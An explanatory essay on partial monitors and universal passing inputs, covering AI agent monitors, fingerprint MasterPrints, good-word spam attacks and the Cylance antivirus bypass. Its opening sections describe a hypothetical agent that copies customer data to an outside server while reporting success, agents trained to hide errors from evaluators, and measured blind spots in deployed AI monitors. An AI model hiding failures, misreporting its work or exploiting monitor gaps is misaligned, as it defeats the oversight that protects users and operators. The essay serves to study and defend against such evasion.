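# AI monitors that check only part of the evidence, and inputs that pass most of their checks

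## What a partial monitor is and what makes an input universal

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. It reads files, runs commands, calls other software and responds to the results. Companies that deploy agents often use a monitor, which is a person, a program or another model that reads a record of what the agent did and either accepts or flags it. The record of a long task can run to hundreds of steps, and many monitors read only some of them.

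Suppose a company asks its agent to remove duplicates from a customer database, and a monitor reads only the last page of the agent's forty-page record. On page 12 the agent copies the customer list to an outside server. On page 40 it reports that the duplicates are gone and the tests pass, and the monitor accepts the record. Real monitors have a similar limitation. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that mainstream guardrails usually look at only the current turn or a short rolling stretch of recent context. In long records, signs of harm may be sparse, surface many steps after their cause, or exist only in a combination of steps that each look harmless.

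One missed violation is an ordinary error. The problem is bigger if the monitor passes any record with a tidy last page, because adding the same page to any record would then get it passed. The question is when partial checking lets one input, or one fixed addition to any input, pass most checks at once, and when a partial check prevents this.

### Evidence, views and thresholds

The evidence is everything someone could read about a case: the prompt, the model's reasoning, its actions, and its answer. The view is the part or summary of the evidence that the monitor receives, and a partial monitor is one whose view leaves something out. A violation is what the monitor is meant to catch, and a false acceptance is a violation it lets through. In the database example, the evidence is forty pages, the view is one page, and the violation is on page 12.

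Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks programs while they run, makes the same split. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives each observer an observation function, which keeps only the facts that the observer can see about each event in a run. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines a monitor as a function from the observed trace to a risk score between 0 and 1, so the score depends only on what the monitor observes.

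A monitor turns a score into a decision by using a decision threshold, the score at which it starts to flag. A lower threshold means fewer false acceptances but more false alarms (harmless records that the monitor flags). *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples and found a consistent trade-off between the two errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a deployed classifier that decides whether the riskier actions of the company's coding agent may go ahead. A quick first stage, tuned to flag readily, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks only what the first one flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% is a rough figure because the dangerous set held only 52 real cases.

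Adjusting a monitor's threshold helps only if malicious records generally get higher suspicion scores than benign ones. In *Paranoid Monitors*, standard monitors scored benign records higher on average once the context passed 30,000 tokens (word fragments), so moving the threshold would not fix the problem.

### Two records with the same view

Suppose record *a* is acceptable, record *b* contains a violation, and view(*a*) = view(*b*). The monitor's verdict is a function of the view, so it gives both records the same verdict and either wrongly accepts *b* or wrongly flags *a*. If the monitor instead randomizes, accepting that view with probability *p*, it wrongly accepts *b* with probability *p* and wrongly flags *a* with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, the same total as for a monitor that reads nothing.

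This derivation does not depend on how capable the monitor is. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives a general accuracy ceiling for monitors that read one transcript. In the limiting case, where clean and violating runs look alike, even an arbitrarily strong judge is at chance. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a version for monitors that may also probe the system. The two error rates still sum to at least 1, however many observations the monitor makes.

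*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs graphics drivers by running shell commands and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. A log without errors could mean either that the agent left the system alone or that the installation failed and the agent hid the failure. If the human evaluator interprets such logs optimistically and the evaluator's ratings train the agent, the agent learns to hide errors. Training can therefore make ambiguous views more common than they would be by chance. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state yields one fixed observation, suboptimal agents trained on such ratings look better than they are, sacrifice some performance to make a good impression, or both.

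Anthropic's classifier has this kind of blind spot by design. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands the agent issues), but not the agent's prose or the tools' output. If the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against hostile text in the tool results.

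The argument is valid, but it applies only when the views are identical. A monitor can leave out evidence and still detect a violation if the violation changes the evidence it does check. Bollig's toy systems illustrate this. Each emits the signal *p* step after step, and each may suffer an error that the observer cannot see directly. In one system, *p* continues after the error, so faulty and healthy runs look the same forever. Another switches to the signal *r* soon after an error, and an observer who sees *r* can infer what happened. A third also switches, but after an arbitrarily long delay, so the observer will eventually detect the error but can't say by when. The last-page monitor can detect the copying on page 12 only if it changes something on page 40.

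A monitor can also decline to decide. Bollig allows a third verdict, "?", for views that don't determine the answer. This is the right verdict for an ambiguous view, but *a* and *b* still get the same verdict, and someone then has to investigate further. Language models seem to underuse this option. When Xu offered them a "cannot verify" option on provably undecidable cases, they chose it 12.6% of the time. Safety can also come from outside the monitor. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* mentions systems whose design rules out the unsafe state in advance, and operators who permit only actions that would be safe under both readings.

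### Evidence that never arrives and evidence that goes unused

A monitor can also miss evidence that is in its view. In Xu's experiments, an assistant sometimes reveals another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value is of the wrong type, such as a blood group where a delivery address should be. A 20-line program catches every case, but nine language models averaged 60.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Xu then added one sentence asking whether the value was of the right kind for the field, and the average of the seven models in that test rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same sentence did not help on cases where clean and leaked values looked alike (50.3% before, 49.2% after), because an instruction cannot supply evidence that is missing from the monitor's view.

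Neglect gets worse as inputs get longer. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model built to make constrained decisions. Its accuracy was 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but 74.5% on inputs of around 20,000. In a separate test, Jev and two general-purpose language models all did worst when the sentence that mattered was near the middle of the input.

People neglect evidence too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command was on the screen, but only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison, and the testers had none of their own files at stake, so careful users may well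 do better than 13.6%. It is harder to explain away the decline within sessions, from about 17% of the dangerous commands caught early on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Showing a monitor more evidence fills gaps in its view but can make it more likely to neglect some of what it sees. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave it more context about the code repositories involved, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But when Anthropic had earlier added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic guesses that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to frame its own conduct. To try to address both problems, TRACE uses one model to condense the whole record into a small internal summary and a second model to read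 that summary alongside the full record. On a benchmark of long conversations, its safety rate fell from 79% to 76% as the context grew, while the rate for a rival method that keeps a running memory fell from 78% to 55%.

### Why monitors read less than everything

The oldest reason to monitor only part of the evidence is to reduce overhead. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) describes early work by Stoller and colleagues, who sampled a program's events for this reason and used a statistical model of the program to fill the gaps. Partial monitoring also reduces delay. Claude Code lets its agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check, so routine coding isn't held up. Privacy can also make records unavailable. When Anthropic searched real sessions for harm, it used only those from accounts that had opted in to data use.

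Human time also limits how much evidence gets checked. Lang and colleagues expect that evaluators will by default not see everything an assistant does, since checking all of its behavior takes longer as tasks grow more complex. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many of them click without reading. Designers also sometimes withhold evidence to protect the monitor, since a fuller view is not automatically safer. Anthropic, for example, removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision.

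### Three meanings of "universal"

Researchers use "universal" for three things. The first, a universal addition, is a single fixed change that makes most inputs pass. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) looks for one faint pattern *v* that changes the label an image classifier assigns to most natural images. If *k*(*x*) is the label of image *x*, then *k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*) must hold with probability at least 1 − δ over randomly drawn images, while *v* stays below a set size. In the database example, the tidy last page corresponds to *v*.

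A universal input, which some authors call a master key, is a single input that passes most of the checks in a family. In *Evolutionary Methods for Generating Synthetic MasterPrint Templates*, Roy, Memon and colleagues describe fingerprint images that happen to match many other fingerprints. Each stored fingerprint is a separate check, and the attacker presents the same image to all of them.

An input transfers when it succeeds against a monitor or model other than the one it was built for. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists universal attacks and transferability under separate headings in its terminology. The two can occur together, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their patterns "doubly universal" because they work across images and, to some extent, across networks. That extent varies, and the pattern they built for the network GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of labels there and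 39.2% on another network, VGG-16. A high success rate across inputs on one monitor is therefore weak evidence of success against others.

### When every check can fail but no input passes them all

"Some input passes every check" is a much stronger claim than "every check has some input that passes it", though the two sound alike. Suppose three checks each read one third of a record, and four records each contain a violation.

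| Record | Check 1 (first third) | Check 2 (middle third) | Check 3 (last third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: traces in the middle and last thirds | passes | flagged | flagged |
| B: traces in the first and last thirds | flagged | passes | flagged |
| C: traces in the first and middle thirds | flagged | flagged | passes |
| D: steps that look harmless within any one third | passes | passes | passes |

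Without record D, in the bottom row, every check still has a record that passes it, but no record passes all three. Adding record D makes the stronger statement true as well, that a single record passes every check. The stronger statement implies the weaker one, but inferring the stronger from the weaker is a mistake that logicians call a quantifier shift. Fooling a hundred monitors with a hundred different inputs therefore doesn't show that any one input would fool them all.

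The difference determines what a defender gains by running more checks. Running all three catches A, B and C and leaves only D. But a record whose traces sit in just one third passes two of the three checks without any skill on anyone's part. When checks read small, separate parts of the evidence, a violation confined to one place passes most of them automatically, so catching it depends on whether the check that reads that place runs.

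That depends on how the monitor picks its part. Under fixed selection, it always reads the same part. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses a fixed rule to build context from an agent's long history. It keeps only the most recent turns and a compact summary of the actions, and replaces older screenshots with a fixed marker. Its safety detector is separate and checks after every action. Anyone who knows a fixed rule has only one check to pass. If the monitor always reads the last third, for example, record C is enough.

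Under random selection, the monitor picks a part at random for each check. Record C passes one time in three, and those odds shrink with more draws. Record D passes every time, whichever third is picked. Random selection removes the advantage of knowing where the monitor will look, but it doesn't help against a record in which every part looks clean by itself.

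## Partial fingerprint sensors

A phone's fingerprint sensor is a partial monitor. It is often too small to read a whole fingertip, and the finger lands a little differently each time. In *MasterPrint* (2017), Roy, Memon and Ross explain that phones make up for this by storing several partial prints of the same finger at enrollment (the setup step), so that at least one will match when the owner comes back. Many phones also let the owner enroll several fingers. With *n* fingers and *k* stored prints of each, a new print is compared with *n* × *k* stored prints, and the phone unlocks if any one matches.

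Each extra print stored on a phone makes it more likely to unlock for strangers as well as for its owner, whereas extra checks made the monitor in the three-check example stricter.

Fingerprint software often describes a print by its minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or forks. It gives each pair of prints a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the probability that two prints from different fingers will match. A higher threshold lowers the FMR but raises the false non-match rate, the share of same-finger pairs that the software rejects.

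The false match rate (FMR) is an average over pairs of prints from different people. At an FMR of 0.1%, one such pair in a thousand matches. But a few prints that match unusually many others could account for many of those matches, and an attacker would need only those few.

### Searching for MasterPrints

Roy, Memon and Ross looked for such prints in two public datasets, which Roy and colleagues used again in 2018. FingerPass DB7 has 12 partial prints from each of 720 fingers, recorded with a capacitive (electrical) sensor. FVC 2002 has 800 full prints, eight from each of 100 fingers. The researchers cropped the full prints into 8,220 overlapping squares, each less than a sixth the area of a full print. They used the commercial program VeriFinger to compare every print with every other, and picked out those that matched the most prints from other fingers.

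The researchers called a print a MasterPrint if it matched at least 4% of the others. They found 92 MasterPrints on average in batches of 800 partial prints, according to NYU Tandon's announcement of the work, *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?*, but only one among 800 full prints. Each comparison was between two single prints, so the number of prints a phone stores did not affect these results. Partial prints produced more MasterPrints because a small print has few minutiae and some regions look alike on many fingers. The minutiae of the MasterPrints were often concentrated near the upper delta, a triangular junction of ridges, where minutiae tend to be less distinctive.

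The researchers also made synthetic MasterPrints. They started from the best real ones, and a program altered the minutiae step by step, keeping the changes that increased the number of matches.

Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017) reprints the paper's main results. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, five MasterPrints tried one after another matched 26.46% of users in the FingerPass data and 65.20% in the FVC data. Averaged over the FMR settings, synthetic prints did better by about 4 percentage points on FingerPass and 3 on FVC. NYU Tandon attributes the 26 to 65 percent range to synthetic prints, but the paper lists the gain from synthesis separately, which suggests that the range came from real prints. Much of the gap between the datasets probably reflects the number of stored prints per finger, which was 12 in FingerPass and about 80 in FVC.

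### The arithmetic of many chances

Suppose a print matches a share *q* of all stored prints, and each person has *k* stored prints. If the matches were independent, the print would miss all *k* of a person's prints with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ and match at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. One MasterPrint in the FingerPass data matched 1.4% of the partial prints. With 12 stored prints per person, the formula predicts that it would match 1 − 0.986¹², or about 15.6% of people, compared with the 10.6% the paper reports.

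The gap arises because the matches cluster on the same people. A match rate of 1.4% over 12 prints each means 16.8 matching prints per 100 people. If the matches were independent, they would fall on 15.6 people, but they fell on 10.6, or about 1.6 matching prints per matched person. Clustering is expected because a person's 12 prints all show the same finger and often overlap. If the MasterPrint always matched all of a person's prints or none, it would match only 1.4% of people. The actual 10.6% is much closer to the 15.6% expected under independence than to 1.4%, so storing 12 prints gave the attacker most of the benefit of 12 independent chances.

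We can use the same numbers to roughly separate the two causes. At this setting, an average print matches 0.1% of other people's stored prints, and the MasterPrint matched 1.4%, or 14 times as many, because the small view makes some prints far more common than others. The 12 chances account for a further factor of about 7.6, from 1.4% of prints to 10.6% of people.

Making many comparisons would be a problem even without MasterPrints. Trying five ordinary prints against 12 stored ones makes 60 comparisons, which at an FMR of 0.1% would succeed against up to 5.8% of people. With 80 stored prints, there are 400 comparisons and the figure rises to 33%. Repeated comparisons with ordinary prints could therefore account for up to half of the 65% result. But in the FingerPass data, the MasterPrints did more than four times as well as ordinary prints would be expected to.

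### DeepMasterPrints

The synthetic MasterPrints of 2017 were lists of minutiae, but an attacker needs an image to make a fake finger. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues produced whole images in *DeepMasterPrints* (2017; appeared at a biometrics conference in 2018). They trained a neural network to turn a list of 100 numbers into a realistic partial fingerprint. A search program then varied the numbers, scored each image by how many people it matched, and built the next round from the best ones. An image counted as matching a person if it matched any of that person's 12 stored prints. The researchers ran the search on half of the FingerPass fingers and tested the finished image on the other half.

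The table shows the share of FingerPass users that each kind of print matched under VeriFinger. The last row comes from the 2018 paper by Roy and colleagues, who still used lists of minutiae but with better search methods.

| Prints tried | FMR 0.01% | FMR 0.1% | FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MasterPrint, 2017 method | 1.88% | 6.60% | 33.40% |
| Five MasterPrints, 2017 method | 6.88% | 30.69% | 77.92% |
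| One DeepMasterPrint | 1.11% | 22.50% | 76.67% |
| Five MasterPrints, better search | 17.5% | 47% | about 95% |

(The print that matched 10.6% of people was an individual example, so it need not agree with the 6.60% here.)

At the two looser settings, one DeepMasterPrint did much better than one earlier MasterPrint. At the strictest setting it did no better, matching four of the 360 test fingers (1.11%). It had matched 6.94% of the fingers used in the search, so most of that success did not carry over to new people.

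Bontrager and colleagues also tested whether images built for VeriFinger transferred to two other matchers. The image based on capacitive prints matched 2.78% of people on Bozorth3, an open-source matcher, and 3.61% on the commercial Innovatrics software, both at an FMR of 0.1%. They describe the Bozorth3 result as around 30 times better than an average fingerprint, but they seem to have divided the share of people matched by the rate for a single pair of prints. An ordinary print with 12 chances to match each person would match up to 1.2% of people, so the advantage may be only two- or threefold. A second image, based on inked prints, matched 23.06% of people on Bozorth3 but 0.83% on Innovatrics, so transfer was uneven, as it was for the image pattern built for GoogLeNet.

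### Later work

An attacker who knows something about the target can do better. In *PrintListener*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) built separate master prints for each broad type of fingerprint, such as whorls and loops. At an FMR of 0.01%, five attempts matched 27.9% of fingers in a dataset of partial prints and 9.3% in a dataset of complete ones. These rates, which allow for wrong guesses about the type, were 1.8 and 2.6 times those of ordinary MasterPrints.

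There seems to be no direct successor to DeepMasterPrints from 2025 or 2026, but two studies are relevant. *Conditional Synthetic Live and Spoof Fingerprint Generation* (2025) compared ordinary synthetic prints with real ones in two sets of about 31 million pairs. None matched at thresholds set for a 0.01% false acceptance rate, and a fixed threshold gave only 118 matches in one set and 155 in the other. Nobody had optimized these images to match many people, so the result suggests that synthetic prints are not master prints by default. However, images from Bontrager and colleagues' older generator falsely matched at twice the rate of real prints, even before the search for master prints.

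The other study, *Continual Few-shot Adaptation for Synthetic Fingerprint Detection* (2026), concerns defense. It calls synthetic fingerprint detection "an unexplored problem" and points out a weakness in detectors trained on known fakes, which rely on new fakes having the same telltale flaws.

### From simulations to phones

All these match rates come from software comparing digital files. Roy stressed this in 2017, and Memon added that a phone maker may or may not use minutiae-based matching. In Biometric Update's *Researchers find smartphone fingerprint sensors potentially vulnerable to masterprints*, Memon estimated that a glove with a MasterPrint on each finger could open 40 to 50 percent of iPhones within five attempts. He was extrapolating, since the team had not tested iPhones. Andy Adler, a biometrics researcher at Carleton University who was not involved, thought the threat was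 almost certainly less worrying than presented but still "pretty darn bad".

The tested matchers include two commercial products, VeriFinger and Innovatrics, but not the matchers inside phones, which manufacturers keep closed. Chen, Yu and Zhai (2023) write in *InfinityGauntlet* that modern phones use other image features instead of traditional minutiae methods. They also write that the industry conventionally considers a phone secure if its false acceptance rate is below 0.002%.

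That figure is much stricter than a direct comparison with the settings in the table suggests, because it applies to the phone's whole decision about one enrolled finger, while the FMR in these experiments applies to one pair of prints. With 12 stored prints, even the strictest experimental setting, 0.01% per pair, allows a rate of up to about 0.12% per finger, or 60 times the convention. At the phone rate, an ordinary print tried against five enrolled fingers would succeed about 0.01% of the time, and five such prints about 0.05% of the time. A master print made for a phone's own matcher would succeed more often, but how much more often is unknown. The steep drop in match rates at stricter settings suggests that the headline figures of 26% to 65% greatly overstate the risk to a phone that meets the convention.

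An attacker also has to turn the image into a physical print that a sensor will accept. In *No Thumbs Up in Pictures*, 370 inexperienced participants made glue or silicone copies from photographs of their own fingers, and five used them to log in to a phone. These participants were copying the right fingerprint, whereas a master print at best approximates it. Skilled forgers would presumably succeed more often.

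### Remedies

A larger sensor captures more of the fingerprint. Synaptics, which makes fingerprint sensors, says it invested in larger ones partly for this reason, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers develop neural network training method to generate effective fingerprint fakes*. The company has an obvious interest in the argument, but the contrast between 92 MasterPrints and one supports it. Full prints can still be MasterPrints, however. When Zhou and colleagues examined 1,825 full prints from another dataset, 146 (8%) met the 4% definition. The count depends on the matcher and its threshold as well as the area of the print.

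Storing fewer partial prints gives a MasterPrint fewer chances to match. In *MasterPrint Attack Resistance*, Roy, Memon and Ross (2019) tested this without changing the size of the prints. With about 415 heavily overlapping partial prints stored per finger, five MasterPrints succeeded 32% of the time at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. Storing only four to seven randomly chosen prints lowered the success rate to 12%, and choosing them carefully lowered it to 6%. The selection method favored prints that matched the owner's other prints well and scored low against a bank of known MasterPrints. The researchers tested it with MasterPrints from outside that bank.

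The view did not change, so the fall from 32% to 12% comes from having fewer chances to match. The fall is modest for such a large cut in stored prints. Neighboring crops in the full set were only nine pixels apart, so many of the 415 chances were nearly identical.

Storing fewer prints makes the system reject its owner more often. On the FingerPass data, it rejected the right finger 23% of the time when the reduced set was chosen carefully and 28% when it was chosen at random. Keeping every print gave the fewest rejections. A stricter matcher has the same drawback. In *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation*, Joshi, Mazumdar and Dey (2019) required features to match exactly instead of approximately. No MasterPrints remained in their data, but the system rejected about 35% of the prints it should have accepted.

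Liveness checks avoid this trade-off between matching strangers and rejecting the owner because they use other evidence. They examine the texture of the object on the sensor and the contrast between its ridges and valleys to reject artificial materials. A master print on silicone must then pass as skin as well as match a stored print. Requiring both makes the phone stricter, whereas storing an extra print makes it more lenient. Liveness checks can also reject some real fingers, and they protect only against fakes whose material they can distinguish from skin.

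## Keyword filters and additive scores

A master print has to resemble parts of many people's fingers, and finding one takes a long search. Filters that add up points for words are easier to fool, because the same few words can help almost any message get through.

An additive spam filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate email. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Malware detectors often do the same with features of a program, such as the functions it calls or the text strings in its file. A plain list of forbidden words is the simplest case, in which each listed word has a weight of 1, every other word has a weight of 0, and the threshold is 0.

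The weights usually come from training. In a naive Bayes filter, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate email. Adding logarithms multiplies the ratios, so a word that is twice as common in legitimate email roughly halves the odds that the message is spam. The filter is "naive" because it treats words as independent within each type of email, so the score is a plain sum in which a word counts the same whatever surrounds it.

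### Why the same words help every message

Let *wᵢ* be the weight of word *i* and *nᵢ*(*m*) the number of times it occurs in message *m*. The score is *S*(*m*) = Σ *wᵢnᵢ*(*m*). Appending a fixed text *A* adds *nᵢ*(*A*) to each count, so

*S*(*m* + *A*) = *S*(*m*) + *S*(*A*).

The last term does not depend on *m*. If *S*(*A*) is −4, every message loses 4 points.

Suppose the threshold is 5 and the filter has blocked three messages with scores of 6, 8 and 12. Appending harmless text worth −4 lowers the scores to 2, 4 and 8, so the first two messages pass and the third is still blocked. In general, an addition worth −*a* lets through every blocked message that was at most *a* points over the threshold. These three were over by 1, 3 and 7 points, so an addition worth −7 would let them all through. An additive score does not limit how much harmless text an attacker can append.

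Many filters record only whether a word occurs, so adding a word that is already in the message has no effect. Adding a given set of words still lowers the score by the same amount for every message that contains none of them, and an attacker can choose words that spam rarely contains.

Unlike the usual partial monitor, this filter checks every word, but it decides using only the total score. Spam padded with harmless words can have the same total as an ordinary letter. The suspicious words are still in the message, so a better way of combining the evidence could catch the spam.

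### Good-word attacks on spam filters

Daniel Lowd of the University of Washington and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research measured this weakness in their 2005 paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labeled. Both filters add up weights, but maximum entropy training chooses the weights that best separate spam from legitimate email. They set both thresholds to block 10% of legitimate messages, a high rate that they attribute partly to users' labeling mistakes.

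They then scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message was 1 point over the threshold. Adding words worth −1 point in total would therefore get half of the blocked spam past the filter. The table shows how many words that took and how many test messages the attacker had to send to find them.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in public texts, rare in spam | 112 words (no tests) | 149 words (no tests) |
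| First good words found by testing | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

Adding random dictionary words to disguise spam made it look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using those words. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but a tester needed to add far fewer words to get spam past it. Its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a single word could lower the median spam message's score by almost two thirds of the amount needed to pass the filter.

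In a second experiment, Lowd and Meek added good words to each spam message one at a time, stopping when it passed or after 100 words. With the best words, 87% of the spam blocked by naive Bayes now passed, and 99.9% of the spam blocked by the maximum entropy filter did. They drew the words at random from a list of 1,000, so different messages received different words. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, instead appended the same seven words to every spam message in one public collection and the same four words to every spam message in another. Every message got past an ordinary filter. They chose the words with full knowledge of the filter's weights, which a spammer would rarely have.

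The only effective remedy that Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. After they retrained the filters on spam containing the good words, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But retraining only changes which words have negative weights, and as long as some words have them, an attacker can look for a new list. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can adapt faster than spammers.

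An adaptive attacker can defeat retraining. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, simulated 30 months of Android malware detection. Each month the detectors were retrained, and the attacker, who knew each new model, adapted to it by inserting fragments of harmless apps into the malicious ones. Despite the retraining, the attack evaded Drebin, a detector with an additive score, with all the malware that Drebin would otherwise have caught. Some neural networks recovered better, and the attack's success rate against one fell from 100% to 26%.

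### The Cylance bypass

In 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber got most of the malware they tried past Cylance's antivirus product, PROTECT, by adding text to the files. PROTECT used a neural network to score files from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (harmless). Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) describes how the two bought a copy and worked out which features it scored. They noticed that Cylance had whitelisted (marked as trusted) certain families of legitimate programs, including an online game. They appended text strings from the game to malicious files, which left the malicious code unchanged.

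Mimikatz, a hacking tool, went from a score of −799 to 998, and the WannaCry ransomware went from −1,000 to 545. The researchers then tried 384 other malicious files, and about 84% passed. The product also failed to recognize the malicious behavior when they ran the modified files on a machine it protected.

Cylance's network was not a plain sum, so the proof above does not cover it. Adding the same strings to both files would have raised an additive score by the same amount, but Mimikatz gained 1,797 points and WannaCry 1,545. The scale stops at −1,000, which may account for some of the difference. The network still had the same basic flaw, because enough harmless features could outweigh the harmful ones.

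Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness" of some attributes of good files. The company was more guarded in a later post, quoted in TechBeacon's *When machine learning is hacked*, which said the flaw misled the model "in limited circumstances". Cylance also disputed the label "universal bypass", according to SC Media. CERT Coordination Center's official vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives a success rate of about 85% from the outside report and 50% from Cylance's own tests. If "universal" means that one addition works for most inputs, the first figure clearly qualifies and the second is borderline. Both are high for an addition that didn't have to be tailored to each file.

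Cylance released a patch within three days. It added checks for tampering, strengthened the model against features with disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center thought the remaining features "almost certainly" still allowed similar attacks and advised vendors to keep using other detection methods as well. Ashkenazy also doubted the fix would be simple, because without the bias toward games, the product had been flagging legitimate games as malware.

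### Scores that no addition can lower

A more basic remedy is to stop any feature from counting in a file's favor. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier *f* as monotone if *x* ≤ *x*′ implies *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′), where *x* and *x*′ are lists of feature values and *x* ≤ *x*′ means that no value in *x*′ is lower than the corresponding value in *x*.

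Suppose that adding content never lowers a feature value, and that a monotone filter *f* with threshold *t* blocks the original file *x*, so *f*(*x*) > *t*. The padded file *x*′ satisfies *x* ≤ *x*′, so *f*(*x*′) ≥ *f*(*x*) > *t*, and the filter blocks it too. This holds however much the attacker adds and however well they know the filter.

An additive filter is monotone if none of its weights are negative. Harmless words then get a weight of zero, and no added text can lower a score. But harmless words no longer lower the scores of legitimate messages either, so some that used to stay below the threshold now exceed it. The designer must either block more legitimate email or raise the threshold and miss more spam.

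Herzog and colleagues reduce this drawback partly by replacing the sum with a maximum. Their detector, MalSets, turns each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest number in each position, so an extra feature can never lower these maxima. The final score adds them up with non-negative weights, which guarantees that extra features can't lower the score either. None of the researchers' five attacks succeeded against this design, but when they allowed negative weights, the strongest attack got 96.5% of detected malware through. A version that summed the numbers was just as robust, because none of the numbers were negative, but it was slightly worse at detecting malware when nobody was attacking. Against the detectors that were not monotone, even adding harmless fragments chosen blindly worked on 62% of detected malware on average.

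The table compares ordinary and monotone filters when nobody is attacking.

| Filter | Measure | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, 2006 collection (Fleshman and colleagues) | Accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam, 2007 collection (Fleshman and colleagues) | Accuracy | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Windows malware, byte sequences (Fleshman and colleagues) | Accuracy | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Windows malware (Incer and colleagues) | Malware detected at about 1% false alarms | 74.6% | 61.9% |
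| Android malware (Herzog and colleagues) | F1 score | 48.1% | 38.4% |

The F1 score combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Incer and colleagues also dropped features that attackers can easily change, so monotonicity may not explain the whole loss of 13 percentage points.

Whether the monotone filter is worth using depends on how common the attack is. About two thirds of the messages in both collections were spam, and all of the spam passed the ordinary filters once it contained the good words. On these figures, the monotone filter makes fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary filters once roughly a fifth of the spam contains good words in the 2006 collection, or a tenth in the 2007 collection. This comparison treats blocking a legitimate message as no worse than missing a spam message, and few email users would accept that. The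 published precision and recall imply that the monotone filter blocked around 15% of legitimate email in the 2006 collection.

Some of the accuracy lost by making a detector monotone is unavoidable for a given set of features. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must score it at least as high, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. This was true of 32% of the malware in Herzog and colleagues' data when detectors recognized only 10,000 chosen features. Reading every feature reduced the share to 3%.

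A defender can also run both kinds of filter and block a file if either one flags it. Incer and colleagues tested one such pair, which detected 73% of malware with 1.1% false alarms. The monotone filter alone caught 56%, and adding content to those files could not get them past it. Microsoft added monotone models to its Defender antivirus in late 2018, alongside ordinary ones, and says one of them blocks malware that nothing else caught on about 200,000 devices a month. But Microsoft feeds the models' outputs into another model instead of blocking every file that any one of them flags. Added content may therefore get malware through, since additions that lower an ordinary model's score could also lower the combined score.

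### When an addition removes evidence

The proof requires that adding content never lowers a feature's value, but some common features violate this. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of a feature that measures the proportion of a certain byte in a file's text. An attacker may be unable to delete those bytes but can lower the proportion by adding others. On a standard feature set that includes such proportions, a monotone neural network resisted all the attacks on only 71.5% of malware samples, compared with 82.0% for an unconstrained network. With 40 hand-picked features that are hard to reduce, the monotone network resisted every attack, but it was much worse at telling malware from harmless programs.

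Fleshman and colleagues found that their monotone version of MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, still let through 0.6% of the padded malware. The network fills the unused space after a short file with a special padding value, and training had made that value raise the malware score slightly. Appending anything, even random bytes, displaced some of the padding and lowered the score. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites later studies that also got past this network by appending content.

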